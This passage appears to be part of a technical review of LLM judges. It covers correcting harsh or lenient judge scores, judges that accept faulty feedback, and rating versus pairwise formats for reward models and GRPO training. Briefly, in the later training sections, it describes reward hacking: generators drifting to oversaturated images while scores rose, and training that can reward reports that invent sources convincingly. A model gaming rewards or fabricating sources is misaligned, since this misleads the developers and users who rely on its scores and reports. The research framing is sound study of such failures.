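Subtracting a judge's average offset works nearly as well when the offset is estimated from 30 essays as when it is estimated from many more. The judge's scores scatter by about 159 points around that offset, and subtraction doesn't reduce the scatter. An offset estimated from *n* essays is itself wrong by about 159/√n points, or 50 points with ten essays, which brings the combined error to √(159² + 50²) = 167 points. With 100 essays, the error in the offset shrinks to 16 points and adds little to the total.

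The straight-line correction gave the judge's scores the same average and spread as the human scores. Its small advantage over subtraction could be due to chance. Matching percentiles, which gives the judge's top tenth the scores of the human top tenth and so on, did worse because 100 essays are too few to estimate so many details well.

The remaining error matters most near a pass mark. For the harsh judge that had wrongly failed 56% of the essays, subtracting the offset cut that share to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The judge still gets about one essay in four wrong, so Sunkavalli advises against letting any of the twelve judges decide alone.

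A team that plans to correct its judge should also compare candidates by their error after correction, because raw error can rank them misleadingly. The offset and the remaining error add in squares, so removing a known offset leaves an error of √(raw error² − offset²). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest raw error of the twelve judges, 243 points, but its offset was 189, and removing it lowers the error to 153, the smallest of all. Llama 3.3 70B had an offset of only 30, so correction lowers its error only from 183 to about 180, the largest of the corrected errors.

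A correction can also become outdated when the grading model changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies, and scores shifted by more than chance would explain in every pair. Sonnet 4.6 scored essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched versions between two terms could mistake such a shift for a change in its students. Anchoring each version separately on 100 essays reduced the false change to within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Having both versions score the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

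A new rating form also requires new anchors. When Sunkavalli asked the judges for one overall score instead of five sub-scores, some became much stricter or more lenient on the same essays, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, calculated how many essays it takes to show that a judge is harsh or lenient. Across three datasets the median was five or ten, but one judge needed 1,460 because its scores were off by only about 0.05 points on a six-point scale. An offset that small hardly needs correcting. When the offset is larger, five essays may be enough to show that a judge is harsh but not how harsh, so a team needs more than the minimum to set a correction.

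Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating and removing offsets before trying anything as expensive as retraining the judge. But removing an offset doesn't fix compressed or inconsistent scores. When a Llama judge in their study graded the content of learners' essays, its scores had both problems, and its agreement with people was mediocre even though it was only 0.02 points too generous on average.

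### Judges that accept faulty work

Verdicts of "valid" or "invalid" need a different correction because they have no scale to shift. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback, and human experts checked the feedback from six of them. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but it also rejected more valid feedback than any other judge.

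This kind of leniency is easy to miss when most of the work is good. Let *v* be the chance that a judge accepts a valid item and *w* the chance that it catches an invalid one. If a share *g* of the items is valid, the judge accepts

p = g × v + (1 − g) × (1 − w)

With *v* = 0.96 and *w* = 0.25, the judge accepts 94.4% of items when 92.5% are valid (about the average in this study), which looks accurate. When only half are valid, it still accepts 85.5%.

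To correct for leniency, Jain and colleagues propose a veto rule that counts feedback as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. They compared how well different methods estimated the share of valid feedback from the six models. The largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge and 14.8 for a majority vote. After they repaired many of the missing or malformed verdicts, the largest error was 4.8 points for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto rule.

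The veto caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. Adding more judges of the same kind would probably not help much, because they miss the same items. No voting rule can recover the 26% of invalid items that all 14 judges missed. If each judge had caught 20% of invalid items independently, all 14 would have missed the same item only 4% of the time.

The other remedy leaves single verdicts alone and corrects only the total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* solves the formula above for the true share of valid items:

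g = (p + w − 1) / (v + w − 1)

If the same judge accepts 90% of a new model's answers, the estimate is 0.15 / 0.21, or 71%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also notes that *v* and *w* must be estimated from items with human labels, and small errors in them change the result considerably. If the judge actually catches 20% of invalid answers instead of 25%, the estimate drops to 62.5%, and if it catches 30%, the estimate rises to 77%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces this instability to the denominator, which is close to zero for a judge that barely separates good work from bad, so the correction is least reliable for the most lenient judges.

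Jain and colleagues apply the same relationship to all 196 pairings of writer and judge at once to find the 14 shares of valid feedback and 28 judge error rates that fit best. Acceptance rates alone can't determine these values, because a high rate could mean good feedback or a lenient judge. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback reduced it to about the level of the veto rule, and labels for five models' feedback reduced it to 1.2 points. The labeling took about 200 person-hours, according to the team's project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*.

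The 1.2-point error is less impressive than it looks, because five of the six models had nearly the same share of valid feedback, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Ignoring the judges and guessing the average of the other five models each time would give an average error of 2.3 points. The 1.2 also isn't directly comparable to the veto rule's 2.8, because it is an average over six tests of one model each, while 2.8 is the largest of six errors. A harder test would include models that often give bad feedback.

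The regression also assumes that a judge makes mistakes equally often for every model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative that measures the judge's error on a small human-labelled sample from the model under test. Suppose people accept 75% of the sample, and the judge accepts 92% of the sample and 90% of all the other answers. In the simplest version, the estimate is 75 + (90 − 92) = 73%. This method requires new human labels for every model, but it doesn't rely on error rates from other models.

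### Ties and shared errors

A correction that depends only on a judge's score cannot separate two items with the same score. In the test by Huang and Zhou, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest direct score. Of those 87, 61% were above the acceptance threshold, compared with 40% of all the papers, but there was no way to choose the best 20 from their scores. GPT-5's many tied scores in Landesberg's study would pose the same problem. Probability-weighted scores can break some ties, but a developer has to collect them while the judge is grading. Tournaments can also produce ties, as in the Swiss tournament of 11,513 papers, which produced only 23 different scores.

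A matched cut-off also needs a known base rate. A conference can decide in advance how many papers to accept, but a developer checking a new model's answers usually doesn't know how many are good. Anchors avoid this problem if their scores are right. Random mistakes in the anchor scores average out as the number of anchors grows, but a shared bias does not. If the people who scored the anchors were all a point too generous, the corrected scores will also be a point too high.

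## What each format does to reward models and reinforcement learning

The rating format affects both the labels used to train a reward model and the rewards a language model receives during reinforcement learning. Training depends on the differences between scores, so a judge that scores everything a point too high can make a pass mark unreliable without harming training. Noise and ties matter more in training, and later corrections mostly can't remove them.

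### Why developers collect comparisons

Early work on human feedback, such as Christiano et al. (2017), trained reward models on people's choices between two outputs. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) give a practical reason for this in *Peering Through Preferences*. It is easier to say which of two poems in Shakespearean style is better than to decide how many points out of 7 one of them deserves. But a plain choice doesn't show how much better the winner is.

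Some developers still ask only which answer is better, with or without a tie option. Others ask for a graded preference, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does on a five-point scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both separate ratings and graded preferences for the same answers. During training, the reward may also come from sources other than a reward model, such as programs that check an answer or LLM judges that score it against written criteria (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026).

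### The same answers, rated and compared

Bansal and colleagues ran the first close test of ratings against pairwise comparisons. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them in pairs. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its choice changed with the order. People did the same two tasks on a smaller set. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4, and checked whether these agreed with the pairwise choices.

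| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Comparison ties, ratings pick a winner | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs labeled by people and 58.0% of pairs labeled by GPT-3.5. In most of these pairs, one format produced a tie and the other didn't. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time for people and slightly less often for GPT-3.5. Ratings tied more often than comparisons, probably because about 80% of ratings were above the middle of the scale.

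Much of the disagreement between people's ratings and comparisons may not be caused by the format. In a separate check, Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, people's ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63% of the time. Changing the format therefore seems to cause little more disagreement than changing the person. A better test would have the same people repeat each format.

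Some of the differences look like effects of the format. For one pair, people who compared the two answers preferred one because it was dense, while people who rated that answer marked it down for being dense and for straying from the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate compared with picking an Alpaca answer at random.

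| Reward model | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The study concludes that each evaluation format favours the model trained with that format. The evidence is good for comparisons but weak for ratings, where a lead of 0.7 points on 553 instructions amounts to about four instructions. The data suggest that the comparison-trained model had an advantage that people noticed when comparing and missed when rating. This advantage could be a real difference in quality that ratings are too coarse to show, or one of the irrelevant features that sway comparisons. A team that uses comparisons for both training and evaluation would have trouble telling which.

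The comparison labels also cost four times as much, $600 compared with $150. Nearly half of them were ties, which the training method had to discard.

### Reward models trained on both kinds of label

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected ratings and preferences from the same annotators in one sitting. Each annotator rated two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could mark a pair as "neither response is valid" when both answers were too bad for a meaningful choice.

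The two formats agreed much more closely here than in the earlier study. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the preference at 0.90. One likely reason is that people who have just rated two answers want their choice to match their ratings. Averaging several annotators also removed some noise. Still, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Since they couldn't call a tie, some of these preferences may have been close to guesses.

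The researchers discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or showed no clear preference on average. They then trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on the labels and tested them on the answer pairs in RewardBench.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

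The usual training method penalises the reward model by −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred answer wins. The weighted version multiplies this penalty by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. The researchers also tried requiring a larger gap in reward for stronger preferences, but this scored 91.5, no better than ignoring preference strength.

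Reward models therefore learned the ordering about equally well from ratings and comparisons, as long as the training used the strength of each preference. The remaining 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Combining the two kinds of label gave a higher score, which suggests that they contain somewhat different information, although that gain is small too.

The models differ much more in where their scores fall. The rating-trained model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, and a 4 means "perfectly helpful". The best model trained with comparisons gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.65 on RewardBench, and a reward of −5 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore recommend rating-trained models for filtering data with a fixed threshold.

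*IRPM* (2026) uses comparison labels to train a model to score answers one at a time. During training, the model scores the preferred and the rejected answer several times each, and its reward depends on how the two groups of scores compare. The trained model saves many judge calls because it doesn't need a second answer for comparison. But comparison labels don't show where acceptable quality begins, so a pass mark on these scores would still need anchor items.

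### Strong and slight preferences

Weighting labels by strength makes sense if people are more certain of strong preferences, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers some evidence that they are. Its 87 participants chose between two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. After three days, ten of them made 75 of the choices again. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first rated it "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had rated it "slightly better".

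The finding is plausible but not firmly established. All the data come from ten people, and a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if the two kinds of choice were equally repeatable. The measure also favours strong preferences, because a one-step move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as inconsistent, but a one-step move from "much better" does not.

The study then used only the 291 "much better" pairs, out of 673, for its reward model. This probably wasted useful data. If we ignore ties and assume that each person has a stable preference but sometimes reports the wrong one, a repeat rate of 58.6% means that a slight preference is right about 71% of the time, compared with 85% for a strong one. Slight preferences are still useful at that accuracy, so giving them a lower weight seems better than discarding them.

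### Rewards relative to a group

Once a reward model or judge is ready, a common way to train a language model with it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and each answer receives a reward *r*. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the standard formula for an answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. These examples use groups of four:

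| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6, 3 | +1.27, +0.35, −0.12, −1.50 |
| 9, 8, 8, 7 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 2, 2, 2, 9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

The top row shows the true qualities of the four answers from the first section, and the row below it shows the lenient rater's scores. That rater's average was 1.75 points too high, but subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every score. Dividing by the standard deviation then widens the narrow range of scores. The resulting advantages are close to the correct ones, except for the two answers that tied.

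When four answers all get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, whether they are all excellent or all terrible. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes the common case in which every answer in a group is correct.

The last two rows show the problem with dividing by the standard deviation. A 9 among three 8s gets the same advantage as a 9 among three 2s, so if the 9 should have been an 8, training still rewards that response as strongly as one that was seven points better than the rest. A single higher score gets a larger advantage in a larger group. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that a single slightly higher reward in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.47, however small the difference. (It uses a slightly different standard deviation, with which 8, 8, 8 and 9 would give −0.50 three times and +1.50.) In a group of two, as *When Rewards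 Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, the advantage depends only on which response scored higher, not on the size of the difference.

Compression therefore harms training through noise. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how a model's answers become more alike as it improves, until a judge scores them all between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. In one group they examined, repeated scores for the same answer varied about as much as the scores of different answers. Dividing by such a group's small standard deviation turns the judge's noise into full-sized advantages.

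One remedy is to subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards of 8, 8, 8 and 9 then give −0.25 three times and +0.75, while 2, 2, 2 and 9 give −1.75 three times and +5.25. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved results when rewards were noisy and finely graded, but made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reports faster improvement, but its method also multiplied the differences from the mean by six.

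That multiplication may matter, because small differences also slow training. *RankBuffer* (2026) reports that a method without the division averaged 45.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 53.1 for ordinary GRPO. Without the division, a judge with a low slope also produces weak signals again, even when its scores are accurate.

### Comparisons and tournaments inside the group

Another remedy is to have the judge compare the answers in each group and to use their ranks or win rates as rewards. Four answers ranked without ties always get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so no answer can stand out as much as a 9 among three 8s does.

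In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained an image generator on scores given to each image separately. The scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark with one reward model and oversaturated with another. They then had a judge compare all 28 pairs in each group of eight images and used each image's win rate as its reward. The unnatural styles no longer appeared, and the score on their own benchmark rose from 63.62 to 69.46.

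Most of that gain may come from the judge, because the pairwise judge was a different model from the one that gave separate scores. When Wang, Li and colleagues kept the original reward model and only converted its scores into win rates, the benchmark score rose about an eighth as much, to 64.32. The conversion did greatly reduce the drift towards dark images, so win rates seem to make training more stable even without a new judge. However, the conversion can't break ties. Scores of 8, 8, 8 and 9 become win rates of 0, 0, 0 and 1, which give the same advantages as the original scores.

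The extra computing time was moderate for images. Calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of sixteen.

Comparing every pair takes more compute when each answer is a long plan or report. *ArenaRL* tested designs that need less compute on an agent that plans trips with search and map tools. The table shows how often judges preferred the agent's plans to those of a stronger model after training with groups of eight. Before this training, they preferred the agent's plans 16.4% of the time.

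| Design | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed opponent | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss tournament | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout first compares seven of the answers with the eighth, which the model writes by always choosing the most likely next word. The results determine the knockout pairings, so that strong answers don't eliminate each other early. The seeded knockout did about as well as comparing all pairs and used half as many comparisons, but the differences between the designs are uncertain because there were only 250 test tasks.

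With groups of sixteen, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%, while GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than before training. On writing tasks, the knockout averaged 80.30 and GRPO averaged 73.60. The format can't explain all of these gains. The judge that gave separate scores received only the final answers, while the tournament judge also received the agent's reasoning and tool use. The travel evaluation graded the reasoning too, and one of its two judges was the model that had judged the tournaments.

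In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison. They trained the same small model to write research reports, using the same data and judge, and changed only how the judge's verdicts became rewards. In their basic tournament, eight reports competed in a knockout, and each earned one point per win. They repeated the knockout with new random draws and added up each report's points.

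| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time to first test | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 hours | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout, run once | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Knockout, run twice | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Knockout, run three times | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 |
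| Knockout, run four times | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Both comparison formats beat the average of the separate-score methods. But the best separate-score method, which normalises each criterion's scores separately, reached 50.7 in the second test, matching the comparison of all pairs. So how a developer processes separate scores can matter as much as whether the judge compares answers.

The advantage of tournaments over all pairs is less certain than their best results suggest. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings, mostly with a single training run each, and the settings' ranking changed between tests. The ten settings average 47.1 in the first test and 51.8 in the second, only about a point above all pairs. The judge used in training also graded the final reports, which may favour the methods that best fit that judge's grading.

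Counting judge calls also understates the training time. A single knockout takes one call fewer than scoring eight reports separately, but training with knockouts took five times as long. Each call in a knockout has to process two long reports, and each round can't start until the previous one finishes.

*RankBuffer* reduces this computation by reusing old judgments. For each prompt, it keeps a short list of earlier answers, sorted from worst to best. The judge places new answers on this list in parallel, then ranks only those that landed in the same gap. The method averaged 57.3 on four benchmarks, 3.8 points more than the best method that scores each answer separately. It nearly matched the strongest method that compares answers directly, while the judge processed less than half as much text. Here too, the same judge served in training and evaluation.

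Comparisons can also add noise to training. If four answers are equally good, equal scores correctly give each an advantage of zero, but a forced ranking still produces advantages from −1.34 to +1.34. These random errors partly cancel over many groups. When *Pref-GRPO* reversed 10% of its comparisons at random, the benchmark score fell by only 1.5 points. A grader's consistent preference for an irrelevant feature, such as decorative citations, would not cancel. When answers are otherwise equal, a ranking rewards that feature as strongly as a real difference in quality.

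### The best of several bad answers

A ranking can't show that every answer in the group is bad. *ArenaRL* gives the top answer a reward of 1 and the bottom one a reward of 0 in every group. Scoring each answer separately doesn't solve this if the algorithm then subtracts the group's mean. Four answers of quality 3, 2, 1 and 1 get advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, the same as answers of quality 9, 8, 7 and 7.

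This is often harmless, and early in training it is useful. *ArenaRL* also trained a model without first showing it any worked examples. The model first scored 0 on a task of finding nearby places, so nearly all its early answers must have been poor. Rewarding the least bad ones raised its score to 71% within 160 training steps.

Training can reinforce a serious fault when all the answers share it. If every report in a group invents its sources, the one that does so most convincingly may win, and training then makes reports like it more likely. Training can also stall if the judge can't tell one bad answer from another, as happened with the early crashes of Yu's lunar lander.

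Like quotas, relative rewards also hide progress, because the average win rate in a group without ties stays at 50% throughout training. Yang and colleagues warn that the reward curve therefore can't show when the model has stopped improving, so they relied on a separate benchmark.

Adding an absolute rule to the reward only partly helps. *Tournament-GRPO* and *RankBuffer* both give extra reward to answers that follow the required format, which separates them from answers that don't. But if all eight answers in a group break the rule, they all miss the same bonus, and normalisation cancels the effect. A developer who wants to stop the model from learning from groups with no acceptable answer has to skip those groups before normalisation. *HelpSteer2-Preference* does something similar with human labels by leaving "neither response is valid" judgments out of the training data.

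A developer could also add an answer of known quality to the group. With a reference of quality 9, the four bad answers above would get advantages of −0.07, −0.40, −0.73 and −0.73, so the best of them would no longer get a positive one. This works only if the reward reflects the size of the gaps between answers. If the judge only ranks the five answers, the best of the bad ones comes second and still gets +0.71. *Save Your Saturated Data* tests the opposite case by adding artificial failures to groups in which every answer is correct. It finds that the resulting larger advantages don't improve performance, so a developer would need to test the reference answer in training too.
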